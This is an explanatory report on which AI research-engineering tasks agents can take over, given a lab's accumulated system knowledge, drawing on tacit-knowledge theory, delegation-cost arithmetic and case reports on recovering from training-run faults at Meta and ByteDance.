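# Automating AI research engineering: which tasks depend on accumulated knowledge of a lab's own systems

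## Research engineering at an AI lab and the knowledge it uses

Research engineers build, run and repair the code, experiments and machines that AI research needs. At a company that trains large AI models, they write the programs that carry out experiments, start and monitor training jobs, work out why results look wrong, and keep thousands of specialised chips working together. During 2026 they handed a growing part of this work to agents, which are AI models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a terminal, a code editor and logs. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) reported that the company had a system that could do clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher several days. Some research engineering tasks need only the skills that a good engineer brings from elsewhere, but others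 also depend on what people have learned about one lab's own code and machines, and an agent may have no way to get that knowledge.

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the model predicts its training data better. The loss measures the error in those predictions, and in a healthy run it falls quickly at first and then slowly. A training run is one continuous job that trains a model, often on thousands of chips for weeks. The chips sit in machines called nodes, which a fast network joins into a cluster. The software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the run's state, so that engineers can return to it after a failure instead of starting over. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of training SmolLM3, a small model with 3 billion parameters. The run still occupied 384 chips in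 48 nodes for nearly a month and used 11 trillion tokens of training data, tokens being the word fragments into which software cuts text. Meta used a cluster of 16,000 chips for its largest Llama 3 model (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, *LLM-PRISM*, 2026).

### From an idea to a training run

OpenAI describes much of AI research as labour-intensive work whose goal is to get an improvement into one of the lab's core models. Researchers design the improvement and write evaluations to judge it. They build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and merge the ideas that worked into a core training run. A failure at any step can delay everything else.

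In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI divided this work into more than sixty tasks across six phases and rated how far current AI automates each one. Its paper, *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), is named after O*NET, the database economists use to look up the tasks that make up about 1,000 American jobs. O*NET describes computer research too vaguely to be of much use here. For example, one of its entries is analysing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software. OpenAI has since used Epoch AI's list to classify what its agents do.

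| Phase | What it covers | Example of a research engineer's part |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to allocate resources | Estimating how many chips and days a test would take |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Planning a small test that changes one thing |
| Build | Code and datasets | Adding support for longer texts to the training code |
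| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | Answering an alert in the middle of a launch |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Comparing a half-trained model with its predecessor at the same stage |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Writing up how the team traced a fault |

Hugging Face followed this sequence when deciding how much of SmolLM3's training text should be computer code. Earlier research had found that code improves models at tasks other than programming and recommended a share of 25 per cent, so the team started there. It ran an ablation, a short training run that changes one part of a known training setup, and scores on English-language tests fell significantly. At 10 per cent code, the English scores were no better than with no code. The team kept the 10 per cent because it wanted a model that could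 write programs, a choice that the measurements could not settle.

Ablations of this kind follow a rule that Hugging Face calls derisking, which is to make no change until a test has shown that it helps. But these tests can miss problems that occur in the full run. SmolLM3's ablations covered 100 billion tokens, and the full run was 110 times as long. Within hours of launch, training speed collapsed in a way that no ablation had shown.

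That kind of trouble belongs to the "run" phase, which Epoch AI divides into three parts. One of them, monitoring runs, means watching training and evaluation jobs, catching problems as they emerge and getting the jobs running properly again. The SmolLM3 team expected between 13,500 and 14,000 tokens per second and treated any lasting departure from that range as a warning. An outsider who didn't know the expected range couldn't tell from the same dashboard whether the speed was normal.

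Hardware infrastructure operations keep a large cluster healthy, busy and quick to recover. At Hugging Face, the replacement for a dead node arrived without the 24 terabytes of training data, and copying the data from a neighbouring node took an hour and a half. The engineers then kept a spare node with the data already loaded and used it for small jobs until it was needed.

The remaining part, inference reliability engineering, concerns models already answering users. Simon Willison's *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three separate bugs that arrived close together in the service running Anthropic's Claude models. The service uses several kinds of hardware, each needing its own optimisations. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

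Epoch AI presents the list as a first attempt, based on a literature review and brainstorming, and asks readers for corrections. It split a task in two wherever it thought AI might automate the halves at very different times, so the list is more detailed than a job description. Real jobs span the phases. For example, Anthropic has advertised for a pretraining engineer who would design, run and analyse experiments and also scale up the training infrastructure. Another Anthropic advertisement, *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling (London)*, covers debugging from hardware errors and networking up to the model's behaviour in training, with evening and weekend calls during launches. It promises recruits institutional knowledge that will grow in ways that "can't be easily transferred". This is recruiting copy and proves little by itself. The advertisement also lists documenting systems, debugging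 approaches and lessons learned among the duties, so Anthropic evidently expects that some of that knowledge can be passed on in writing.

### System context and where it is found

System context is knowledge of a particular codebase, cluster or training run that general skill does not supply. Any experienced engineer knows that a dataloader feeds training text to the chips. But an engineer would need familiarity with Hugging Face's systems to know that SmolLM3's dataloader had never been used in a large training run, which turned out to matter a good deal.

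Much system context is in the code's default settings, launch scripts and comments, and in its history of changes. An agent with access to the repository, where the code and its history are stored, can read all of this, but finding the relevant line in a large codebase still takes work.

More of this knowledge is in logs, dashboards, tickets, chat threads and design documents. Whether an agent can access these records depends on how the team has set it up. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that had agents write every line of a software product. Those agents could not access knowledge in online documents, chat threads or people's heads, so the team kept moving it into the repository. Render, a cloud hosting company, describes a user of the same agent, Codex, who has connected his documents, chat, email and calendar to it through plugins.

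Some knowledge exists only in people's heads. It can be undocumented knowledge, which someone could write down but hasn't, or tacit knowledge, which its holder can't fully put into words. The two are often mixed. When SmolLM3's loss curve began to look noisier, the pattern reminded the engineers of a bug from a few years earlier, when their code had shuffled documents but not the sequences inside a batch. They checked the new dataloader and found that it was reading sequences from each document in order. Someone could have filed a note about the old bug, but the note might not have conveyed what the curve looked like to people who had seen it before.

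Some facts about a system are undocumented and known to no one, so an engineer can learn them only by probing the system as it runs. The *Marin 32B Retrospective*, from a project that trains language models in public, describes an example. The team's training data accidentally included questions from a mathematics test that the team later used to evaluate the model. The engineers had changed their code to drop the file containing the questions, but the cluster kept using a cached copy of the old dataset. Anyone who read the current code would have wrongly concluded that the questions had been removed.

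System context is easily confused with general skill, research judgement and permission to act. Engineers who change employers keep their general skill, but their system context is mostly no longer useful. Research judgement is the ability to choose what is worth trying, and an engineer who knows every quirk of a cluster may still choose badly. OpenAI reports that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Engineers can also have system context but lack permission to act on it. In the episode that Willison recounts, Anthropic's engineers knew where the evidence was, but privacy controls limited how and when they could look at users' conversations with Claude, which slowed the diagnosis. Similarly, if an agent lacks the rights to restart a node, its failure to do so is not evidence of what it knows.

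### An invented example: the loss jumps

In an invented case, a lab is nineteen days into a training run on 4,000 chips when the loss climbs from 2.1 to 2.6 within ten steps and stays there. Three hours earlier, the team had restarted the run from a checkpoint with a code change meant to speed up communication between chips. A few minutes before the jump, the dataloader had opened a new shard, one of the files that hold the training data. One node is running slightly hot.

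The engineer on call has three suspected causes to choose between, and would fix each one differently, by skipping the shard, taking out the node, or undoing the code change. All three fixes probably also require going back to a checkpoint. If the engineer guesses wrong, the jump comes back and hours of work by 4,000 chips are wasted.

| Suspect | Clue that any skilled engineer could read | Clue that needs history with this cluster |
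|---|---|---|
| Bad data shard | The dataloader opened the shard just before the jump | The same source upset last year's model, and the filter written for it then is missing from the new pipeline |
| Faulty chip | One node is hotter than its neighbours | That node ran hot before two earlier failures and passed the standard hardware test both times |
| Recent code change | The change affects how chips combine their results | A setting on this cluster switches the changed code off, so it has never run |

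An engineer who saw only the middle column would probably start with the code change, because it is new and touches something delicate. The facts in the right-hand column rule it out and make the other two look more suspicious. Those facts are also scattered, with the setting in a configuration file, the node's history in a chat thread from the spring, and the filter in the memory of one colleague on the data team.

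General knowledge can do more than the middle column suggests. A skilled engineer would check the loss on held-out text, which the model never trains on. Near step 190,000 of its run, the Marin team saw training loss shift to a new level while the held-out loss did not change, and inferred that the data had changed and the model was sound. Reading the suspect data is of limited help, partly because a single batch can be as long as a book. *Understanding Training Loss Patterns*, a guide for engineers, attributes most spikes to pockets of bad data but warns that the batch just before a spike often looks normal, since the trouble may have started many steps earlier.

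A faulty chip can be harder to recognise. Hardware sometimes computes wrong numbers without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) deliberately produced such errors by flipping bits during the matrix multiplications of small models. Some faults were easy to notice. When they struck the stage that computes the adjustments for each training step, the size of the adjustment, normally about 2 on the paper's scale, jumped in some runs to between 100 and 10<sup>19</sup>. Other faults caused small, brief spikes in the loss that the researchers could not distinguish from ordinary training. The experiments used a single chip and fault rates well above those of real clusters, so they show what corruption can look like but not how often it happens in practice.

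Tyagi and colleagues cite Google's estimate of one such event every week or two while training its Gemini models, and Meta's count of six interruptions in 54 days. They also explain that an average is a poor guide to a particular machine, because some defects appear only at certain temperatures, voltages or workloads. The hot node's own history is therefore more useful to the engineer than Google's average.

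She could also run a test that doesn't rely on the history, by replaying the last few hundred steps from a checkpoint on different nodes with the same data and code. If the jump disappears, the hardware is the likely cause. If it persists, she can undo the code change and replay again, then replay without the shard. Any competent newcomer could design this test, but running it requires spare chips and permission to use them. It also requires a training system that gives the same result twice, and somebody has to know whether the lab's system does.

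Insiders also make mistakes about their own systems. OpenAI engineers tracing crashes in the company's data infrastructure ruled out a hardware fault because the crashes occurred in several regions and on several types of machine. The inference was sensible but wrong, because it assumed that all the crashes shared one cause. That assumption kept them from solving the problem.

### Difficulty or missing context

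Suppose an agent takes the engineer's place and undoes the code change, and the loss jumps again the next morning. The agent may have lacked the ability to diagnose the problem, whatever information it had. Or it may have made the best choice possible from a cold start, meaning without the team's system context, and an excellent engineer hired the day before would have done the same. The central question about automating this work is which explanation holds for which tasks. The lab has to wait for a better model where ability is the limit, but where context is the limit, it can start now by writing things down and connecting its agents to the records.

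Lopopolo attributes his team's slow early progress to an underspecified environment rather than an incapable agent. This is the team's judgment of its own project, which began with an empty repository, so its agents never had to deal with years of other people's decisions. A controlled comparison would be better evidence. It would test the same agent on the same task with and without the facts a veteran would know, alongside a skilled newcomer who has only the information the agent has. If the agent succeeds once it has those facts, it lacked context, and if it still fails, the task is too difficult for it. Records of everyday use cannot separate these two causes as cleanly, because the tasks that take a lab's engineers longest may also be the ones that depend most on the lab's history.

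## Theories of why knowledge of a system is hard to hand over

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur (1985) argued in *Programming as Theory Building* that written context can never be enough to hand over a large program. He was writing about human teams that inherit one another's code, but an agent that opens an unfamiliar codebase is in a similar position. Engineers who complain about an agent's cold starts are describing the same problem. If Naur is right, the obvious remedy of writing down the missing context will not fully solve it for large programs.

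### Programs and the people who understand them

Naur started from two cases. In one, a group of programmers, A, had written a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a computer. Group B wanted a compiler for a slightly extended language on a different computer and decided to build on A's. Group A supplied the annotated code, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice. B then sent A its plans for the extensions. In several major cases, the plans made no use of facilities that the compiler already had and that its documentation discussed at length. B instead proposed patches that would have ruined the design's simplicity. Group A saw this immediately and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing structure. Other programmers later took over B's compiler without A's help. After about ten years, the original structure was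 still visible, but miscellaneous additions had made it ineffective.

The other case was a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring factories, which its producer adapted to each site. The producer's fault-finders had worked on it full time for years, starting while it was still being designed. They diagnosed faults from what they knew and from the annotated code, and could not think of any further document that would help. The programmers who ran particular installations had full documentation and guidance, but still regularly got stuck on problems that the fault-finders cleared up easily.

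The argument that Naur built on these cases has four premises:

1. People will want to change any program that is in use, because the part of the world that it serves keeps changing.
2. To change it well, a programmer has to see how the new demand resembles what the program already does.
3. Nobody can reduce such resemblances to rules, any more than the likeness between two faces or two tunes.
4. The programmer therefore needs knowledge that goes beyond the code and its documentation.

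Naur called this knowledge a theory, in a sense he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory can do the work and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer with the theory of a program knows what each part corresponds to in the world and why it is written as it is, and can tell where a change belongs. Newcomers acquire the theory by working closely with people who have it, much as music students learn an instrument by playing under a teacher's guidance.

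Naur considered a program dead once the team that held its theory broke up, even if the program still ran. He called rebuilding the theory from documents alone "strictly impossible" and argued that a new team should usually discard the code and solve the problem from scratch. He also argued that managers must stop thinking of programmers as easily replaceable.

The compiler case supports a weaker claim. The documentation discussed the facilities that B overlooked, but B failed to see that the discussion applied. A's members could also state the right answer once they saw a concrete plan. They had not managed to write down beforehand every answer B would need, in a form B would recognise. An agent can bring a concrete plan to a veteran for review, as B did. Two anecdotes also cannot show how much a better document would have helped.

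Unlike group B, an agent can also search all the documentation, the change history and the logs before it proposes anything, and can do so again for each new task. The third premise is also much weaker now when applied to machines. In 1985 a programmer had to give a computer explicit rules for whatever it did. Neural networks have since learned to recognise faces from examples, without anyone stating the criteria. If resemblances cannot be expressed as rules, that is still a reason not to rely on documents, but it no longer shows that a machine cannot learn to recognise them.

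It is less clear whether current AI systems form a theory of a large program. Mary Shaw's *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) summarises several papers from a 2026 conference on software architecture in which researchers used AI to work out a system's design from its code. The AI largely recovered the modules, their interactions and their dependencies, but largely failed to recover the abstractions that had led to that structure. The summary gives neither scores nor model names, so it is limited evidence about the best agents of late 2026. Still, Naur would have expected this pattern, because a program's text contains its structure but often not the reasons for it.

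A team's reasons for rejecting an option are the hardest to recover. Suppose engineers try a faster way of saving checkpoints, find that it loses data when two nodes fail together, and delete the attempt without a note. The repository now contains the slow method but no record of why they rejected the fast one. An agent may well suggest the fast one, and its change will pass every test in which fewer than two nodes fail. The change history helps only if somebody committed the failed attempt, and being more capable doesn't help an agent recover a reason that nobody recorded.

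Other knowledge is written down, but outside the code that an engineer is changing. Shaw describes an engineer whose software measured silicon wafers in a chip factory. He changed some data that his component collected for its own internal use, and users elsewhere complained because they had come to depend on it. Fixing a bug could also cause trouble if others had already compensated for it in their own programs. An agent could not have learned of these dependencies from the component's code alone, but it could have found them with access to the other users' code.

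### What people cannot say and what they have not said

In *Tacit Knowing*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) gave an account of why some knowledge is hard to put into words. He later summarized the point in a famous line from *The Tacit Dimension*: "we can know more than we can tell". A cyclist balances through many small muscle movements while attending to the ride. She is aware of the movements only through their contribution to the whole, and would probably fall off if she turned her full attention to them. Polanyi found the same structure in recognition. We recognize a friend's face at a glance, even though any description of it would fit millions of other people. Medical students learn lists of symptoms from textbooks, but can't use them until they have practised at the bedside. A teacher's instructions always leave a gap that the pupil has to close by trying.

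An engineer's feeling that a loss curve looks wrong seems to be knowledge of this sort. A noisy curve reminded the SmolLM3 engineers of an old bug. Their hunch was tacit, but it led them to inspect the order in which the dataloader read its sequences, and anyone could have done that from a one-line instruction. An agent without the hunch might have reached the same check by working through every recent change, though this would have taken longer. Polanyi accepted that analysis can reveal some hidden parts of a skill, as when motion studies identify some of an athlete's movements, but he thought such analysis was always incomplete.

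In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins argues that the word "tacit" covers three kinds of knowledge. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if they made the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge is what the body can do, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and individuals pick it up by living in that group.

Most of what a lab would like to learn from its veterans is probably relational tacit knowledge. Collins writes in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers, that such knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". People may be keeping a secret, or the person who knows may not realise what the other person needs to hear, which he calls mismatched saliences. He saw this mismatch in his early research on scientists who were learning to build a new type of laser. They had to spend time with people who had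 already built one, and he later concluded that a lot of what they learned there could have been put into words.

He also warns that all three sorts feel the same to the learner, because until somebody spells the knowledge out, the only way to get it is through contact with a person who has it. The warning applies to Naur's cases as well. When new engineers learn a cluster by sitting next to a veteran, the veteran's knowledge may only be undocumented, rather than impossible to put into words. A lab can find out by asking the veteran, and an agent's mistakes help by showing the veteran what he had not thought to mention. Labs that try to record such knowledge in context files, documents that tell agents how a codebase works and what to avoid in it, are betting that much of it is relational.

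Collective knowledge is the sort that Collins thinks nobody can make explicit "as far as we can foresee". In his example, machines can take over much of a master baker's work, but judging how far a loaf may depart from the ideal depends on what a society accepts as good bread. A training team has similar standards, such as how much noise in a loss curve it tolerates before stopping a run. Language models have absorbed many conventions from human writing that no one listed for them, so the limit Collins describes looks less secure than it once did. But a dozen engineers may have written down very little of their shared sense of what curve is acceptable.

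### Predicting which tasks resist automation

In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024), the economist David Autor describes how he had earlier used the idea to explain which work computers took over. A conventional program needs every step spelled out, so computers replaced people in tasks that follow explicit rules, such as bookkeeping. They could not do tasks that people perform without knowing how, such as recognising an adult from a baby photograph or making a persuasive argument. He called this Polanyi's paradox and considered it a major limit on automation, because many well-paid jobs consist largely of judgement in one-off cases.

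For research engineering, that reasoning would have implied that scripts would restart failed jobs and copy data between nodes while people kept writing the code and finding the bugs. Those scripts now exist, but agents also write code, and people still do some of the more basic work on clusters. By 2024 Autor had reversed the prediction for AI, which he called "remarkably effective at acquiring tacit knowledge" because it learns from examples. He thought AI was unreliable with facts and rules, but that weakness has shrunk now that agents can run a program to check a number.

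In *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming*, the sociologist Yongjun Zhang (2026) takes almost the opposite view to Autor's, that AI systems work with codified knowledge and have no access to tacit knowledge. They disagree less than it seems, because Autor's examples are skills that vast numbers of people practise and that leave plenty of evidence, while Zhang's are local, such as knowing whether a particular journal editor is sympathetic to a certain type of argument. Machine learning does well on widely practised skills because there are many examples to learn from, and it hardly matters whether anyone can put the skill into words.

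A lab's own training infrastructure produces few faults to learn from. Meta had only six interruptions from silent data corruption, and the next cluster may fail in other ways. Polanyi's insect taxonomist needs years of specimens to become an expert, but a cluster may be obsolete before it has produced that many faults. Engineers can get more examples by causing faults on purpose, as Altenbernd and colleagues did, and labeling the results. A model can also work from a handful of past incidents placed in its instructions, if somebody recorded them.

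Knowledge of a system is hard to hand over when the record omits signals that experienced operators use. Shaw visited a chemical plant that had just moved its monitoring into a central control room. The new room gave the company less control than it had expected, because experienced operators had been catching problems by noticing a strange smell or a change in a sound as they walked through the plant. An agent that monitors a cluster through its dashboards is similarly limited to the signals they display. The lab can log more signals for the agent, but only those that its veterans know they rely on.

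Zhang also argues that every stage of research includes both work to delegate and work to keep. He offers this as a conceptual framework for social science and does not test it, but it seems right for training runs too. Epoch AI's "run" phase, for example, includes both restarting a job from its last checkpoint, which takes little knowledge of the system, and deciding whether a strange reading justifies a restart, which may take a lot.

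### When delegation saves time

Even where an agent can do a task, handing it over may not be worth the trouble. A simple rule shows why. Let t be the time a person would need to do the task alone. Delegating it costs b for briefing the agent and c for checking the result. With probability p the result is good. Otherwise the person does the task after all, which costs t. The expected cost of delegation is b + c + (1 − p) × t, and this is smaller than t exactly when

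b + c < p × t.

Take an agent that succeeds 70 per cent of the time and needs a ten-minute briefing. The following figures, in minutes, are invented.

| | Expert in this system | Newcomer to it |
|---|---|---|
| Time to do the task alone (t) | 30 | 240 |
| Briefing (b) | 10 | 10 |
| Checking (c) | 15 | 60 |
| Cost of trying (b + c) | 25 | 70 |
| Expected saving (p × t) | 21 | 168 |
| Expected total if delegated | 34 | 142 |
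| Success rate needed to break even | 83% | 29% |
| Better choice | Do it alone | Delegate |

Both people are choosing sensibly, and the agent is equally good in both columns. The expert keeps the task because her knowledge of the system makes her fast. If a lab's records show veterans delegating less than new recruits, that does not mean agents cannot do the veterans' work.

The rule treats p, the agent's success rate, as a property of the agent, but p also depends on who writes the briefing. An expert who spends ten minutes on the briefing might mention that a certain setting switches off the suspect code, which a newcomer may not know. The newcomer's agent will therefore probably succeed less often than the expert's, though in this example its success rate could fall to 30 per cent before the newcomer would do better working alone.

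A more serious omission is that the rule doesn't account for failures nobody notices. Zhang argues that checking work takes the same expertise as producing it, so people cannot reliably verify delegated work that they could not have done themselves. This is too strong as a general claim, because an engineer can time a change meant to speed up training without understanding how it works. But timing it would not reveal that the change also corrupts one batch in ten thousand.

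To allow for this, let m be the chance that the check misses a failure, and L the damage a missed failure does, measured in hours of his time, beyond the time needed to redo the task. The condition becomes b + c + (1 − p) × m × L < p × t. If the newcomer misses one failure in ten, delegation is no longer worthwhile once a missed failure does more than about 54 hours of damage. A missed failure in a plotting script is unlikely to do that much damage, but one in the code of a training run on 4,000 chips easily could, so the same person could reasonably delegate the first task and keep the second.

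A briefing can also be reused. If the expert writes hers down and uses it for ten similar tasks, b falls from ten minutes to one minute per task. Trying to delegate then takes her 16 minutes per task, against an expected saving of 21, so she should delegate too. Documentation that takes longer to write than it saves on a single task can therefore still save time overall, as long as the system doesn't change so fast that the text goes out of date.

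The rule counts only the person's minutes. It leaves out the price of running the agent, any delay while it works, the chance to do something else in the meantime, and what the newcomer would have learned by doing the task. On Naur's account, a programmer comes to hold the theory of a system through work such as a four-hour struggle with a dataloader, at least with a colleague on hand to guide it. A newcomer who delegates every such task saves 98 minutes each time but may still need 240 minutes for the same task a year later.

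### How the remaining tasks limit the gain

For a whole project, the gain depends on how much of the work agents speed up as well as on how fast they make it. If f is the share of working time that agents affect and s is the factor by which they speed it up, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. Suppose that agents make 70 per cent of a team's work five times faster. A project that took 100 hours would then take 44, with 30 for the unchanged work and 14 for the rest, so the team would finish about 2.3 times as fast. Even infinitely fast agents would leave the 30 hours of unchanged work, which limits the overall speedup to about 3.3 times. Extending the agents to 90 per cent of the work at the original fivefold speed would raise the overall speedup to about 3.6 times. The lab would therefore gain more from making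 those further tasks suitable for agents than from any increase in speed on the tasks they already do.

The speed-up factor s has to include the time spent on briefing, checking and failed attempts. The newcomer's task fell from 240 minutes to an expected 142, a speed-up of 1.7, regardless of how quickly the agent itself worked.

The formula assumes that every project needs the same amounts of each kind of work as before, but real teams adjust the mix. When code for experiments takes little effort to write, a team may run four ablations instead of spending a morning arguing over which one to run, which saves scarce judgement. The gain can then exceed 3.3. On the other hand, four ablations use more chips and produce more results to interpret, which could make the untouched part larger.

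Economists measure this flexibility by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is higher the more easily one kind of work can replace another. Autor's (2026) lecture slides, *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, give a formula from Jones and Tonetti for the case in which machines do some tasks with unlimited productivity. If those tasks made up a share f of costs and σ is below 1, output grows by a factor of (1/(1 − f))<sup>σ/(1 − σ)</sup>. With f at 70 per cent, the factor is 1.5 when σ is 0.25, 3.3 when it is 0.5, and 37 when it is 0.75. The slides contrast this with a model by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI, and growth can become explosive. That model sets σ to 1 within each sector, which, as Autor notes, removes bottlenecks by assumption. Forecasts of how far agents will speed up AI research therefore depend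 heavily on σ, which is hard to observe.

Amdahl's law also assumes that the hours saved can go to the remaining work, which fails if people lack the system context that work requires. In a hypothetical team of ten, seven people write experiment code and three, who know the cluster, keep the training runs going. Agents make the seven five times as productive. If all ten could look after the runs, the team would finish 2.3 times as many projects. If only the three can, and they were already fully occupied, the team finishes no more projects than before. The seven can't use their spare time to help with the runs until they or their agents learn what the three know.

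## Case reports from large training runs

Since 2022, several AI companies have described what it took to keep their large training runs going. Over those years, conventional software took over most node replacements and job restarts, with little help from AI. Engineers still did the slower work of diagnosing faults that produce no clear error message.

### From manual restarts to automatic ones

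Meta trained OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, on 992 chips in late 2021. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports at least 35 manual restarts over two months because of hardware failures. Each time, engineers paused the run, tested the nodes, removed any that looked faulty and resumed from the last checkpoint. They removed more than 100 nodes, and inferred from this that the job had also restarted automatically more than 70 times.

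The engineers on call kept a 114-page logbook, which Meta published. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing engineer, compared the total computation with the reported speed and estimated that the chips were training for only 52 to 59 per cent of the time. He gives a range because his sources disagree on whether the run lasted 56 or 63 days.

The OPT team also had to deal with divergences, in which the loss rose and did not recover. They got past these by returning to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model. The engineers had noticed that divergences coincided with a collapse in one of the software's scaling factors and a surge in the values in the model's last layer, so they looked for a checkpoint where the scaling factor was still healthy. They also tried a simpler training algorithm, but progress soon stalled and they switched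 back.

Meta had much less of this trouble with Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports few loss spikes and no interventions to correct a divergence. A more stable training recipe removed that work without automating it.

Hardware failures were a bigger problem than before because the cluster had about 16 times as many chips. The job stopped 466 times during 54 days of training. Meta planned 47 of these interruptions, for example to update firmware or change the dataset. The other 419 were unexpected, and the paper lists their causes. The chips in the table are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do the training computations.

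| Cause of unexpected interruption | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs and their memory | 268 | 64% |
| Software bugs | 54 | 13% |
| Network switches and cables | 35 | 8% |
| Unplanned maintenance of a node | 32 | 8% |
| Other parts of a node, such as network cards and power supplies | 21 | 5% |
| Communication timeouts of unknown cause | 7 | 2% |
| Other software dependencies | 2 | under 1% |

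These shares are calculated from the paper's counts. The paper gives a lower figure for GPUs, 58.7 per cent, which seems to come from an arithmetic error in one row.

Only three of Llama 3's interruptions in the whole period needed significant manual work, and the run spent more than 90 per cent of its time on useful training. For OPT, people carried out about a third of the restarts after hardware failures. The figures are not strictly comparable, since the OPT team counted every manual restart and the Llama team counted only interventions it considered significant, but the difference is too large for the definitions to explain all of it. Meta also had little choice but to automate recovery, because Llama 3 had about eight unexpected interruptions a day, at all hours. OPT had about two hardware restarts a day, which engineers on call can manage.

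### How an automated recovery works

ByteDance uses a system called ByteRobust to keep its training runs going. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) describes the system's main principle, which is to remove suspect nodes quickly instead of searching for the exact cause of a failure. Thousands of chips sit idle during a search, so wrongly removing a few healthy nodes usually wastes less computing time.

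The first step is to detect faults. A monitoring program on every node checks the network every 30 seconds, the GPUs every 10 seconds and the operating system every 2 seconds. Without these checks, many faults would go unnoticed until the training software timed out after about ten minutes. The system also monitors training metrics and reacts if, for instance, the loss suddenly grows fivefold or becomes NaN ("not a number"), the result of an invalid calculation.

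What happens next depends on how clearly the evidence identifies a culprit. The system works through a sequence, from cheap remedies to expensive ones:

1. If a check points to a particular node, the system stops the job and removes that node. It usually ignores a single network alert, because network links often recover by themselves, and acts on a second alert within five minutes.
2. If there is no clear suspect, it pauses the job and runs tests. For a communication error, these cover the GPUs, then the connections inside each node, then the connections between neighbouring nodes.
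3. If every test passes, it assumes that the fault was temporary and restarts the job.
4. If the job fails again, it undoes recent code changes and restarts. The team that wrote the code investigates while training continues.
5. If even that fails, it replays part of the training on small groups of nodes to find the faulty one.

When an error message clearly comes from the training code, the system goes straight to undoing the change.

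The replay finds a faulty node by elimination. Suppose a job uses 24 nodes, numbered 0 to 23. The system first splits them into six groups of four neighbours, and each group trains a cut-down version of the model. The group with nodes 12 to 15 fails. The system then regroups the nodes by the remainder when their numbers are divided by six, and the group with nodes 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Node 13 is the only one in both failed groups, so the system removes it. The method assumes that only one node is faulty, which Wan and colleagues say is usually true. It is a systematic version of the replay that the engineer in the invented case could have run when her loss jumped.

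ByteDance keeps standby nodes to replace those that fail, with software installed and self-tests already run, much as Hugging Face kept a spare node with the data loaded. ByteDance uses past failure rates to choose the number of standby nodes, aiming to have enough in 99 per cent of cases, which means four spares for a job on 1,024 nodes.

The job then restarts from a checkpoint. ByteRobust can save one after every training step in the nodes' own memory, which slows training by less than 1 per cent. Each node also keeps a copy on another node that the system is unlikely to remove at the same time. Engineers queue less urgent code changes and install them during the restart after the next failure, which avoids a separate interruption. On about 16,000 chips, restarting with new code took 65 seconds, compared with 768 seconds when the system set up the whole job again.

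Over three months, ByteDance recorded 55,365 incidents in 778,135 training jobs. About 72 per cent were failures with a clear error, 11 per cent were failures without one, and 17 per cent were restarts engineers made to change code or data. Most of the jobs must have finished without incident, so the totals are a poor guide to how often a large run fails. Two production runs on 9,600 chips are more informative. One was a three-month run of a conventional model, and the other was a one-month run of a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

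| How ByteRobust dealt with the incident | Conventional model, 3 months | Mixture-of-experts model, 1 month |
|---|---|---|
| Removed a node after a clear error | 128 | 71 |
| Installed a planned change to code or data | 20 | 31 |
| Removed a group of nodes after a stall or slowdown | 15 | 9 |
| Undid a code change | 12 | 14 |
| Total | 175 | 125 |

Productive training took up as much as 97 per cent of the time. At this scale, the remaining 3 per cent still adds up to about 620,000 hours of chip time over three months.

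Code changes, planned or rolled back, account for 18 per cent of incidents in the first run and 36 per cent in the second. Wan and colleagues explain that conventional models have benefited from years of shared optimisation, while mixture-of-experts models needed many custom changes. Those changes were worth making, because the second run ended up 1.58 times as efficient as it began. But custom code adds to what engineers must maintain, and nobody outside the company has seen it. Late in both runs, the first use of a new feature for training on long texts caused several code-related failures.

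The simple remedies resolved about 65 per cent of failures in 19 runs on at least 9,600 chips. Removing a node after the first checks resolved 33 per cent, a plain retry 23 per cent, and reverting code 9 per cent. Only about 1 per cent needed the replay. About a third of failures are unaccounted for, and these presumably include stalls and slowdowns, which the system handles differently.

These steps require knowledge of ByteDance's own systems. Engineers based the rule about two alerts in five minutes on experience, and the number of spares depends on the cluster's history. ByteDance automated the recovery by turning this knowledge into code. None of the steps requires an AI model, although Wan and colleagues cite an earlier system that used one to read logs after a crash. Other labs could copy the sequence but would have to find their own thresholds.

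Newer work has made recovery faster still. *PHOENIX* (2026) tested a method that replaces a failed node without restarting the whole job. The test used a small model on 64 nodes, with two failures at times drawn from Meta's published failure rates. The job was back where it had been within about 30 seconds. An ordinary restart took 150 seconds, and the job then had to repeat the work done since the last checkpoint, which was more than an hour's worth after one of the failures.

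With faster restarts, diagnosis is the slow part of recovery. *SCOUT* (2026) notes that a restart often clears a software fault, but a hardware fault persists until the faulty part is removed from the job. The chips do no useful work until the system has identified what to remove and which checkpoint is still clean.

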